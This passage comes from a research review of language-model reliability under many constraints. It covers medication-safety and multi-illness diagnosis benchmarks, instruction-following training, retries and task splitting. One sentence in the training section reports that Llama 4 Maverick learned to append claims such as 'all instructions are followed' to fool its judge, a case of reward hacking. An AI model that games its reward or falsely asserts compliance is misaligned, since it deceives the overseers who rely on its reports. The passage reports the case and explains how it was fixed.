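A more basic limitation is that each longer list contains exactly one interaction, and the prompt asks for exactly one pair. The extra drugs make that pair harder to find but add no interactions to report. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognize a safe list or find a second interaction after the first. A patient on ten medicines may have several interactions that affect each other's treatment, and Blotske and colleagues did not test such cases.

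Even so, the models missed some dangerous pairs, such as enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots, and alteplase, which dissolves them. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Ordinary interaction-checking software finds every pair in its database, so a model that misses one in five is a poor substitute.

During a consultation, the danger may come up only in passing. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 generated conversations in which a patient has an illness or takes a medicine that makes a common treatment unsafe. The model had to choose among a safe drug, an effective but unsafe one, and one unrelated to the symptoms. Eight models, none newer than 2025, chose the safe drug in an average of 44% of cases when the danger came from the patient's illness and 28% when it came from another medicine. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 59% and 38%.

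Random guessing would score 33%, so 28% means something drew the models towards the wrong answers. A model that ruled out the unrelated drug but ignored the interaction would presumably split its choices between the two effective drugs and score about 50%. The unsafe drug probably looked like the natural choice because each conversation was written around it. Some of the answers marked as safe may also be wrong, because Zhao and colleagues treated a drug as safe if their database listed no matching danger. The test is therefore better evidence that models can overlook an interaction in a conversation than of how often they do.

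### Reviewing the medicines of 277 real patients

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used real health service records from north-west England. They selected 300 adults from a database of 2.1 million. A hundred had a known risky prescribing pattern, such as a beta blocker for someone with asthma. Another hundred had no such pattern but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor. The last hundred came from the wider group without a risky pattern. The researchers excluded 23 patients because of problems with the data, which left 277.

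The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each patient's coded history, listed any problems with the medicines and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers.

The clinician found a problem in 206 patients, and the model had flagged every one of them, a sensitivity of 100%. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had no problem, so its specificity was 83.1%. These figures measure only whether the model detected that something was wrong. It identified all the problems correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully appropriate response for 71 of those 121. Adding the 59 patients it correctly did not flag gives 130 fully correct reviews out of 277, or 46.9%.

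Even that figure overstates the model's reliability, because leaving a sound prescription alone is the easier task. Among the patients who needed a change, only 71 of 206 (34%) received a fully correct review. The model was rarely completely wrong. In the other 85 patients with a problem, it found at least one real issue, but it also raised mistaken ones in 57 of them and left something out in 28.

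### Does the number of medicines matter?

Normand and colleagues also scored each review from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The average fell by about a fifth, from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Between these groups, the number of pairs of medicines to consider grows from at most six to at least 105. Most pairs are harmless, so the number of medicines is a poor measure of how many constraints apply to a patient.

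It is also unclear whether the medicines themselves caused the fall. Older patients tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines, and the scores had similar negative correlations with all three factors (−0.25 to −0.28). In a statistical model that included all three, none had a significant effect of its own, though the number of medicines came closest (p = 0.055). Together, they explained only 10% of the variation in scores.

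The decline may also reflect a different mix of patients. Patients on few medicines are probably more likely to have no prescribing problem, and the model did far better with patients who had none. The average could therefore fall as lists get longer, even if a longer list didn't make any kind of problem harder to solve.

Long lists of medicines might also cause errors because a model loses track of what is on them. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested this separately from medical judgement. Five open models read the prescription histories of 200 synthetic patients and were asked to list the medicines that were still active. Each patient had between one and 16 active medicines.

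The smaller models missed a larger share of the active medicines as the list grew. Mistral 7B found 96% of them when there was one and 24% when there were 11. Llama 3.1 8B went from finding nearly all of them to finding about 80% when there were ten or more. Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to perfect up to 16 medicines. With the records in JSON, it returned exactly the right list for 196 of the 200 patients.

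The length of a patient's history made no difference, so the smaller models' scores fell because of the number of items they had to report. The layout of the record also mattered. Mistral's average score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 (out of 1) when plain sentences, with the active medicines first, replaced JSON. The median patient had only five active medicines, so the results for the longest lists probably come from few patients. Still, Pator gives good evidence that a larger model can keep track of 16 medicines. The test did not require any model to judge how the medicines fit together.

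### Guidelines applied one by one

The errors in the NHS reviews point the same way. Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 |
| Applying standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works in practice | 30 |
| Choosing an unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 |
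| Factual errors | 25 |

The first four causes account for 153 failures, so errors of context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one.

One patient, a frail woman of 80, had heart failure, coronary heart disease and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker, all standard treatments for her conditions. The model flagged all four as missing and recommended restarting them. The clinician considered this reasonable for a younger and stronger patient, but judged that stopping the drugs had been appropriate as she neared the end of her life. The model checked her against each guideline without accounting for how her frailty changed the treatment she needed.

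Another patient had low blood pressure, heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can become dangerously fast. The model correctly concluded that the patient was taking too many drugs that lower blood pressure, and it recommended stopping nebivolol, a beta blocker. But nebivolol was also controlling the patient's heart rate. Stopping amlodipine instead would have eased the low blood pressure without risking a fast heartbeat. The model overlooked the same kind of interaction as in the essays and schedules, where a change that solves one problem affects another.

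Some failures came from missing information. The records contained codes but few notes, and one woman's record showed type 1 diabetes but no insulin prescription. The model recommended starting insulin immediately. She must already have been receiving it, probably from a hospital whose prescriptions did not appear in her doctor's records. A human reviewer with the same record could avoid this mistake only by knowing how the health service supplies insulin.

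The model's instructions explain other failures. The prompt required a specific action that would resolve the problem, and did not allow a specialist referral alone. The clinician marked the model down for acting before it had gathered enough information. In one such case, the model withheld methotrexate without consulting a specialist, although only specialists manage that drug. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their demand for decisive action may have made the model look overconfident.

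In other cases, the model broke instructions that would have prevented the error. The prompt explained that doctors often prescribe two strengths of one drug to reach the right dose. The model still treated ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a mistaken duplicate, although no single tablet provides the intended 3.75 mg. The prompt also said that preventive medicines need no intervention in patients with very high frailty or a limited life expectancy, which is directly relevant to the 80-year-old woman. These instructions look like the conditional rules that Qi and colleagues found agents tend to miss in long system prompts, and better medical knowledge would not necessarily prevent such errors.

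The ratio of six to one also depends on how the researchers classified failures. They counted stopping amitriptyline at once as a failure of context, although the need to reduce the dose gradually is arguably a fact about the drug. The same applies to several patients on methotrexate for whom the model failed to notice that folic acid was missing. Reclassifying such cases as factual errors would lower the ratio, but factual errors would remain a minority.

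The researchers estimated that 48.3% of the mistakes would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One mistake, an instruction to stop verapamil immediately without finding out why the patient was taking it, could have caused severe harm.

### One reviewer who had seen the answers

All these verdicts come from a single clinician, who saw the model's answer while judging each patient. This makes it easier to agree with a plausible suggestion and to miss what the model missed. The researchers estimated the effect by running the model ten times on each patient. It again flagged the patients it had originally flagged 96.4% of the time, but again passed those it had originally passed only 62.9% of the time. From these rates, they calculated that a repeat run would agree with the clinician about whether there was a problem in roughly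 87.8% of patients, compared with 95.7% for the run the clinician saw.

The perfect sensitivity is therefore likely to be too high. The true share of fully correct reviews may also be below 46.9%, since the clinician could be influenced more easily when judging the details than when judging whether a problem exists. The same model averaged only 0.459 out of 1 when new answers were automatically compared with the clinician's verdicts, which also suggests that the original results were too high. However, the two scoring methods differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

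Quality also varied widely between repeated runs on the same patient record. On average, the best of a patient's ten automated scores was 0.55 higher than the worst.

Other settings and models did no better in the automated comparison. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high lowered its score slightly, to 0.435. MedGemma, which has medical training, scored 0.239. The secure system that held the records could not run the largest models, so the study provides little evidence about how the strongest models of 2025 would have performed, and even less about those of late 2026.

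### Models against pharmacists

The NHS study did not test human performance, because it used the clinician's judgement as the standard. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 hospital pharmacists and a range of models the same 100 questions about prescription errors. The pharmacists had two hours and could not look anything up.

| Type of question | Best model | Most senior pharmacists |
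|---|---|---|
| One correct option (51 questions) | 94.1% (Grok 4) | 90.2% |
| Several correct options (10 questions) | 80.0% (Qwen3 235B) | 23.3% |
| Short written answer (39 questions), score out of 1 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.322 |

The best models came out ahead on all three question types. On questions with several correct options, people also had trouble getting everything right at once. The most senior pharmacists scored 0.757 on F1, a measure that gives credit for each correct option and deducts for wrong ones, but they chose exactly the right set in only 23% of answers. With ten questions, that percentage is imprecise, but the gap between partial and complete success is too large to be explained by rounding or luck on one question.

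This result is evidence against the idea that models are simply worse than professionals at prescriptions, but it is weaker evidence about complicated patients. The questions came from training textbooks, which choose cases with a clear lesson and which the models may have seen during training. Pharmacists normally work with reference books and often specialise, so a closed-book exam across all of medicine puts them at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues do not break the scores down by the number of medicines. On the written answers, which are closest to a real review, even the best performer earned less than half of the available credit.

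### One to four illnesses in the same patient

A patient's illnesses, like their medicines, can be hard to separate. A cough may come from one illness and a fever from another, or either illness may cause both. In the benchmark *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (September 2026) varied the number of illnesses from one to four and asked models to name them all.

The main set of cases uses DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patients covering 49 conditions that can cause a cough, sore throat or trouble breathing. Each patient in DDXPlus has one illness. To create a patient with three, software picked three illnesses that can occur together, took a record for each from patients of the same sex and similar age, and merged the symptoms. It discarded the result if any illness had no finding unique to it. Every patient also had one or two unrelated complaints, regardless of the number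 of illnesses.

In one condition the models read the full record, and in the other they could ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions. In both, they had the list of possible illnesses and were told that a patient might have more than one. An answer counted as exact only if it named every illness the patient had and no others. The table shows the share of exact answers, with 200 patients in each row.

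| Illnesses | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other four models did no better overall in the interviews. On a second set of cases, built from a decision guide for sick children, GPT-5.6's score with the full record fell more gradually, from 39% to 24%, then 12%, then 10%.

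These scores probably understate what the models can do. Kesmen and colleagues switched off written reasoning or set it to the minimum, partly to save money. They justify this by citing earlier work in which reasoning did not stop models from losing accuracy over long conversations. But that work is weak evidence about the full-record condition, which involves no conversation, and reasoning greatly improved accuracy on logic grids, where a model also has to combine many clues. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown how well a person would do.

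The records usually contain enough information to identify all of a patient's illnesses. The researchers trained a simple statistical program on about 80,000 other patients from the same software, and it identified the exact set of illnesses for 99.5% of patients with one illness and 79% of those with four. Comparing doctors or general models with this program would be unfair, because it had learned how the software builds patients, which they could not have done.

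### Too many diagnoses, then too few

GPT-5.6's score of 30% for patients with one illness seems strangely low. The usual mistake was to add illnesses the patient did not have. Averaged over the six models, answers based on the full record included the true illness 89% of the time but typically named about two illnesses when there was only one. Telling the models that patients may have several illnesses could have encouraged this.

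Among patients with more illnesses, omissions became the main error. The models named an average of 89% of the true illnesses in patients with one, and 55% in patients with four. They therefore got worse at finding each illness, in addition to having more illnesses to miss. If they had still found each illness 89% of the time, and their misses had been independent, they would have named all four in about 63% of patients. The actual share was at most 55%, because it cannot exceed the average rate for each illness.

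The interviews lowered the share further, from 70% with one illness to 32% with four. Suppose a model has an independent 32% chance of naming each of four illnesses. It will name at least one in 79% of patients and all four in about 1%. Many medical benchmarks give full credit for a single correct diagnosis, so this model would score higher on patients with four illnesses than on patients with one, because more answers count as correct.

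Kesmen and colleagues tested whether models just needed to know how many illnesses to look for. Telling them the true number helped when there was one illness, presumably by discouraging extra guesses, but had mixed effects with two or more. The researchers also asked Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, for only the most likely illness. It named an illness the patient had in 54% of patients with one illness and 42% of patients with four. Each figure comes from 50 patients, so the drop may be noise, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect when any of four answers would be correct.

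### Poor questions or poor conclusions?

A model can miss an illness because it never asked the right question or because it misread the answers. To separate the two, the researchers built pairs of patients from seven respiratory illnesses. Both patients in a pair opened with the same complaint, but only one had a second illness. GPT-5.6 and a decision tree, a program that picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, each chose questions from a fixed menu. The researchers then swapped the evidence between GPT-5.6 and a statistical program. The table shows the share of exact answers.

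| Evidence | Who made the diagnosis | One illness | Two illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 35.7% | 17.3% |
| Decision tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Statistical program | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| Decision tree's questions | Statistical program | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| Full record | Statistical program | 85.7% | 78.6% |

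For patients with two illnesses, giving GPT-5.6 better questions raised its score by about six points, while keeping its own questions and replacing its judgement raised the score by more than 28. It also asked questions inefficiently, using all 20 in almost every interview, while the tree needed an average of 7.5 for patients with two illnesses.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of GPT-5.6's judgement, because the statistical program had been trained on patients of exactly this kind. Exact scoring also heavily penalises a model that tends to add diagnoses. Given the full records of patients with two illnesses, GPT-5.6 named 78% of the true illnesses. If its misses were independent, it would have named both illnesses in about 61% of these patients, but only 26.2% of its answers were exact, and 38% listed three or more illnesses.

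The paired design also directly measures the effect of one added illness. From the full record, GPT-5.6 named a given illness 85.7% of the time when the patient had nothing else, and 77.4% when the patient also had a second illness. The statistical program's rate fell by 3.6 points in the same comparison. GPT-5.6's drop of 8.3 points is clearly above zero, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

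### Following the first illness

Kesmen and colleagues call the models single-hypothesis trackers, meaning they settle on the illness that the opening complaint suggests and keep asking about it. The best evidence is an experiment with 195 patients who each had two equally severe illnesses. GPT-5.6 interviewed every patient twice, once with an opening complaint based on each illness. It named the illness behind the opening complaint 65% of the time and the other illness 32% of the time. Every illness took both roles, so the difference must come from the order in which the symptoms came up in the interview.

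The label is somewhat too strong if it means that a model can identify only one illness per patient. GPT-5.6 named the opening illness in 65% of interviews and the other in 32%. If the two were independent, it would have named both in 21% of interviews, but it did so in 17%. This gives a φ of about −0.16, meaning that GPT-5.6 was slightly less likely to name one illness when it named the other. Gemma 4 also named the opening illness more often (58% against 41%), but it named both in 24% of interviews, as independence predicts. Some patients are easier to diagnose than others, which raises φ and could hide a slightly stronger negative association. On these figures, though, the main problem is that the models usually miss the second illness, whether or not they name the opening one.

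Their questions help to explain this. In interviews by four open models, the researchers gave the transcript after each question to a fresh copy of the model that couldn't see the interviewer's earlier guesses. The illness behind the opening started 8 points ahead of an equally severe second illness and was 16 points ahead by the time the interviewer stopped. The fresh copy could only have picked up this widening gap from the answers, so the questions must have brought out more evidence for the opening illness. The final gap is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 29 points.

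Another experiment added a hint of the second illness to the opening by replacing two symptoms that belonged only to the first with two that both illnesses can cause. GPT-5.6 then named the second illness in 51% of patients, up from 37%. But it named both in only 32%, up from 27%, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the gain in naming the second illness came from patients in whom the model dropped the first.

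Longer interviews did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions, even though it had been told to keep investigating after finding one likely illness. When the researchers made it continue to 20 questions, it correctly identified an average of 1.3 illnesses in patients with two, 1.4 in patients with three and 1.9 in patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added along the way were wrong.

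## What restores reliability under many constraints

Which remedy helps depends on why the answer failed. A second attempt can fix a random mistake, but it can't reconcile contradictory instructions. Splitting a task into parts helps little if each part depends on the others. The effort required ranges from rewriting one prompt to making a hundred extra model calls for a single answer.

### Planning, checking and trying again

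Vasileva tested three ways to improve answers without changing the model, each on three models. The simplest, asking for a plan before the answer, made no difference. At eight constraints, the fitted curves give a per-constraint rate of 64% both with the request for a plan and with a control prompt of the same length. Two models wrote a plan every time and the third in 56% of its answers, so the models were not simply ignoring the request.

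Thinking before answering can still help. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored models on 1,645 conversations using expert-written criteria, which averaged about six to ten per conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro met every criterion in 68.4% of answers with its normal reasoning and in 60.9% with minimal reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was only 0.2 points. A model that already reasons well enough by default may gain nothing from being asked to plan.

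A larger output allowance mattered more in Vasileva's test, where it alone raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's 50% limit by two constraints. This remedy requires only the extra tokens the model uses, so it makes sense to rule out cut-off answers before trying anything more elaborate.

Self-correction gives the model its own answer back to check and revise, which requires a second call for every answer. It raised the joint success rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. Vasileva attributes the gains to the second pass fixing answers that nearly passed. DeepSeek may also have gained because the second pass gave it more room to write and another chance to mark its final answer correctly.

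The last method was to request five separate answers and count a success if any of them met every constraint. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Five independent attempts should raise a success rate of 33% to 87%. That 53-point gain is about the most that five attempts can add. Vasileva's predicted gains for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick peaked at 51 to 54 points, but the actual gains peaked at 22 to 24, roughly two-fifths of the prediction. Retries and self-correction each moved the 50% limit by only one or two constraints.

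The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that a model always succeeds on 20 of 100 prompts, never succeeds on 40, and succeeds one time in three on the remaining 40. Its average success rate is still 33%, but five attempts raise it only to 55%, because the extra attempts help only with the last group. This gain of about 21 points is close to what Vasileva measured. The model kept failing on the same prompts, even though its five answers to a prompt were almost always worded differently.

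Retries also require a way to recognise which answer passed. A program can check a word count, so the system can stop at the first success instead of making all five attempts. For tone or medical judgement, there may be no reliable way to choose the answer that passed.

### Rewriting the prompt

When the difficulty lies in how the instructions fit together, changing the prompt is a more direct remedy. Repeating scattered rules at the end of a long chat, for instance, removed at least half of the misses in the conversations about images. Anand and Chattaraj went further and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite whole lists of instructions. Their request told it to:

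- group the instructions by type, with reasoning first and format last
- merge instructions that overlap
- add a note wherever two instructions conflict, saying which has priority
- produce a numbered checklist that ends with a reminder to verify every item.

A rewritten prompt can be reused for every later question with the same instructions, so rewriting adds little work per answer. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, it raised the per-constraint rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini, the weakest of the three models, and by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate for Sonnet itself fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

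Two control prompts tested simpler explanations. One padded the original list with extra text, and the other sorted it by type without rewriting anything. The table shows the per-constraint rates with 20 instructions.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Padded | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
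| Sorted only | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Neither length nor order explains the rewrite's gain for GPT-5-mini, but padding alone produced more than half of the gain for Gemini. Anand and Chattaraj also point out that the rewrite beat both controls for every model, though for Sonnet it only did less damage than the controls. The controls don't show whether the merging, the priority notes or the closing reminder accounts for most of the rewrite's effect.

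A smaller test with nine models from three companies showed a similar pattern. The scores of the largest model from each company changed by between −2 and +4 points, while most of the smaller models gained between 5 and 12. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already works out the structure of a list as it reads, so stating it explicitly adds nothing.

Even in the best case, the rewrite restored only about 12 of the roughly 76 points that GPT-5-mini's rate had lost between one instruction and 20. Some of the remaining loss cannot be recovered, because no wording lets an answer satisfy two contradictory instructions. A priority note can at least determine which instruction the model drops, but in this experiment the rewriting model set the priority and had no information about which instruction mattered more to the user.

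### Training on many checked constraints

Training can make a model much better at meeting each constraint, while retries and rewriting generally don't. Small improvements on each constraint combine to greatly increase the chance of meeting all of them at once.

Training needs many examples of heavily constrained prompts with good answers, but constraints combined at random often contradict each other. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided most contradictions by starting with about 30,000 existing answers and listing constraints that each one already met. They used programs to identify features such as length and a language model to identify features such as tone. They then added some of these constraints to the original prompt, had four models write new answers, and had the same models choose the best one. The finished prompts have 13.4 constraints on average, and the researchers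 put the cost of the data at about $175.

They trained two small models on these examples, then continued with reinforcement learning, using the share of constraints met as the reward. The table shows the joint success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row shows the model trained on the original data, without the added constraints.

| Model | 5 constraints | 10 | 15 | All (15 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
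| Llama 3.1 8B, original data | 19.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RECAST data | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 22.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 13.5% |

The training roughly tripled joint success at the highest loads and slightly lowered it at five constraints. Joint success rates are still very low, averaging 7.4% for the first row and 10.9% for the third. Guo and colleagues report averages of 27.0% and 32.0%, which also include separate scores for the program-checked and model-judged constraints.

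He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, using a model judge that checked each answer against a full list of criteria. The share of answers meeting every criterion in AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. They had to train the judge too, because the untrained version agreed poorly with human experts. Early in the work, Maverick learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge. This stopped after they added two criteria, one against such self-praise and one against unfinished answers.

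### Should partial success earn a reward?

The AdvancedIF training rewarded an answer only if it met every criterion. The model trained this way scored 58.1% overall, compared with 53.6% when He and colleagues gave partial credit instead. A mixture of the two rewards reportedly scored 55.7%, but its scores in the three categories average only 52.8%. Partial credit did better than the strict reward in one category, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%). The strict reward's advantage is therefore less clear than it appears from the overall scores.

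When a prompt has many constraints, a model may learn nothing from a reward that requires meeting all of them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores zero, none is above average. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 58% of the time, with unrelated failures, would meet them all about once in 54,000 answers. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI therefore gave partial credit when they trained a small model on prompts with 10 to 40 criteria in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026).

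Partial credit that rewards every constraint equally lets a model raise its score by perfecting the easy constraints and neglecting the hard ones. To correct this, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, made each success worth more the rarer it was in a group of answers. If 14 of 16 answers include a keyword but only two have the right word count, including the keyword earns 1 − 14/16, or 0.125, and meeting the word count earns 0.875. They also rewarded rare pairs of successes and began by training the model on 900 examples in which it had met a hard constraint. On IFBench, a test of checkable constraints, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 18.5% before training, 35.1% with equal rewards and 44.3% with the new method.

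*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of identical scores by varying how randomly the model writes each answer in a group and comparing answers with a fixed standard as well as with each other. With one to six constraints per training prompt, these changes improved strict success by up to 5.0% over the standard method.

### Does the training carry over to heavier loads?

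The most direct evidence, from RECAST, is not encouraging. Guo and colleagues trained model versions on prompts with at most 5, 10 or 15 constraints, and each version performed best when the number of constraints was close to that in its training prompts.

Work from 2026 mostly shows transfer to new kinds of task at similar or lighter loads. Mehta and colleagues' training raised the share of criteria their model met by 15.5 points on new prompts of the same kind, and raised its AdvancedIF score by 8.4 points. But AdvancedIF has fewer criteria per prompt than the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a gain of 24.7% on IFBench, which was excluded from training, but does not break the gain down by load.

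By contrast, Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that their method helped less by the third turn of a conversation. They trained a model on prompts with three to five instructions each, then tested it on Multi-IF, where each of three turns adds a rule. The full method raised the score by 18 points at the first turn but only 6 at the third. The third turn has no more rules than the training prompts, so the smaller gain may come from having to follow rules across several messages.

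Newer general models have improved reliability faster than any of these experiments did. Mehta and colleagues confirm that Surge AI's June 2026 ranking counted a task as passed only if the answer met every criterion, and that the best model passed 40.4% of tasks. The best score in late November was 73.7%. If Surge kept the same measure, and failures on different criteria are unrelated, the error rate on each criterion fell from about 4% to 1.5% in under six months.

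### Splitting the task into familiar pieces

A model that handles short tasks well may not need further training if a program can turn a long task into short ones. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab studied one such system, the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long input in a file so that the main model receives only the parts it requests. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends them to fresh model calls and combines the results.

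In some of the tasks, the model must label each of many short pieces of text before it can answer a question about the whole. The main model learned to send the pieces out in batches. A text eight times longer needs more batches, but each call still looks like one the model can handle. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab call such a task locally in-distribution, because every call is familiar even if the whole task is new.

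The model was trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the program, its scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short ones. Without it, the same model often learned the short tasks faster but did much worse on the long ones. In the most extreme case, training used inputs of up to 64,000 tokens with two items to find, and the test used up to 4 million tokens with eight. Most of the other tests increased only the amount of text, so they are indirect evidence about constraints.

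A further experiment bears more directly on load. The researchers chose 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If failures were independent, the model should have finished about 90% of the chains, but it finished 55.2%. The 97.5% is probably too high because the researchers chose tasks the model had already solved, but even at 90% per task, the model should have finished about 66% of the chains if failures were independent.

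The remedy was for the model to solve one task and then hand the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of the whole system. A hint to do this lowered the model's success rate to 47.2%, but after training on examples of the technique, it finished 77.5% of the chains. This suggests that much of the loss in reliability came from keeping earlier tasks in the same history.

Learned ways of splitting tasks do not transfer everywhere. Training Qwen3.8 27B on the short tasks raised its average score on eight harder benchmarks with a different structure from 46.1 to only 48.5. Training on artificial tasks designed to need the right kind of splitting raised it to 58.5. That version still needed considerable computation, about 98 extra model calls and 385,000 tokens per task, though this was roughly half of what the untrained system used.

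### When the constraints cannot be separated

Splitting a task works if each piece can be solved without knowing the answers to the others. An essay with a letter ban, a word limit and an acrostic can't be split this way, because all three constraints govern the same words. If three model calls each wrote an essay that met one constraint, there would be no way to merge the essays. The restaurant schedule looks easier to split because it divides naturally into days, but a choice that works on one day can make another impossible to staff. The step that combines the days then has to do the search that the split was meant to avoid.

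The same problem arises with patients. A separate call for each illness would wrongly apply guidelines one by one, as the NHS model did. A separate call for each pair of medicines is safer but would still miss the three-drug combination that harms the kidneys. Covering every pair and every group of three would take 560 calls for a patient on 15 medicines.

Checking an essay is easier to split into independent tasks than writing it. Once the essay is written, one program can count its words while another searches for a forbidden letter.

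### Checkers, solvers and drug databases

A reliable checker can identify exactly which constraints a model missed, but the model still has to fix one without breaking another. Guo and colleagues tested Divide-Verify-Refine, a method that splits a prompt into its constraints, checks each with a program and asks the model to revise. With the method, Llama 3.1 8B met all the program-checked constraints in an average of 7.0% of answers, compared with 11.4% without it in the paper's main results. Qwen2.5 7B also did worse with the method, at 6.5% against 10.6%.

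Guo and colleagues use the comparison only to show that their own training does better, and they do not discuss the drop. The revisions may have broken constraints that the first answer met, or the method may have misread some constraints. A system with accurate checks could prevent the first problem by keeping the earlier answer whenever a revision meets fewer constraints.

Software can also enforce a rule while the model writes. Constrained decoding blocks any next token that would break the rule, such as one containing a banned letter. This works for letter bans and JSON because a program can apply their rules at every step, but it cannot make the text sensible or accurate. Vasileva mentions it as a way to enforce some constraints from outside the model, but does not test how much it would raise the limits.

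For schedules and logic puzzles, a solver can take over the search entirely, as one did for a small model on very large logic grids. The solver finds an arrangement that satisfies every rule it receives, or proves that none exists. The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates a rule for the solver. If it translates each of 30 rules correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right only 74% of the time. But most rules can at least be translated and checked separately.

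Drug-interaction software simply looks up every pair of medicines on a patient's list, so it finds every interaction between them that is in its database, however long the list is. A language model's job in this part of a medication review should be to make sure the list given to the software is complete.

The software cannot find an interaction that is missing from its database, and a database of pairs doesn't cover dangers that arise only when three drugs are combined. Finding an interaction also doesn't determine what to do about it. Most people on fifteen or more drugs have a potentially serious combination, so the software will normally give a warning for such patients. A list of interacting pairs would not have shown which drug to stop for the NHS patient with low blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat.

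## What tests on simple cases can and cannot predict

When companies choose a model by its score on IFEval, whose prompts contain at most three instructions, and then give it a system prompt with thirty, they assume that success with a few instructions predicts success with many. A hospital would make a similar assumption if it tested a model for diagnosis on patients with one illness, because those cases are the easiest to write and mark, and concluded that the model would also cope on the wards, where many patients have several.

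This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

- A model meets each constraint as often in a crowded prompt as it does when the constraint is alone.
- Failures on different constraints are unrelated, so multiplying the separate rates gives the joint success rate.
- The test contains the same mix of simple and complex cases as the real work.

### The same model with a different mix of patients

In the CLIMB benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash read full patient records and named exactly the right illnesses for 76% of patients with one illness, 23% with two, 4% with three and 0% with four. A test that contained only single illnesses would report 76%. If equal numbers of patients had one, two, three and four illnesses, the same model would score:

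(76% + 23% + 4% + 0%) / 4 ≈ 26%

More generally, let wₖ be the share of cases with load k, and Jₖ the joint success rate at that load. Then:

overall success rate = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + w₃J₃ + …

A clinic where 70% of patients have one illness, 20% have two, 8% have three and 2% have four would see a rate of about 58%. Kesmen and colleagues used equal numbers of patients with one, two, three and four illnesses so that they could compare the four groups, and this mix does not represent any particular clinic. They cite a finding that more than half of people aged 65 and over have at least two conditions. That finding covers long-term illnesses, but many of the test patients have short-term ones, so it cannot be used to weight the four groups.

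The formula requires a score for every load that occurs in practice, but a test of single illnesses supplies only J₁. With the even mix and a J₁ of 76%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 19% (if the model gets all the other patients wrong) to 94% (if it gets them all right).

### Predicting ten instructions from one

Harada and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict the missing scores. Their ManyIFEval test takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and adds one to ten instructions to each, such as a number of bullet points or a ban on commas. The tasks stay the same as the number of instructions grows, so harder tasks cannot explain a fall in the scores. The instructions come from 15 types, and software combines only compatible ones.

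The table compares the actual rate at which models follow all ten instructions with two predictions. The first takes the success rate for an instruction given alone and raises it to the tenth power. The second starts from the success rate per instruction when ten are given together, and also raises it to the tenth power.

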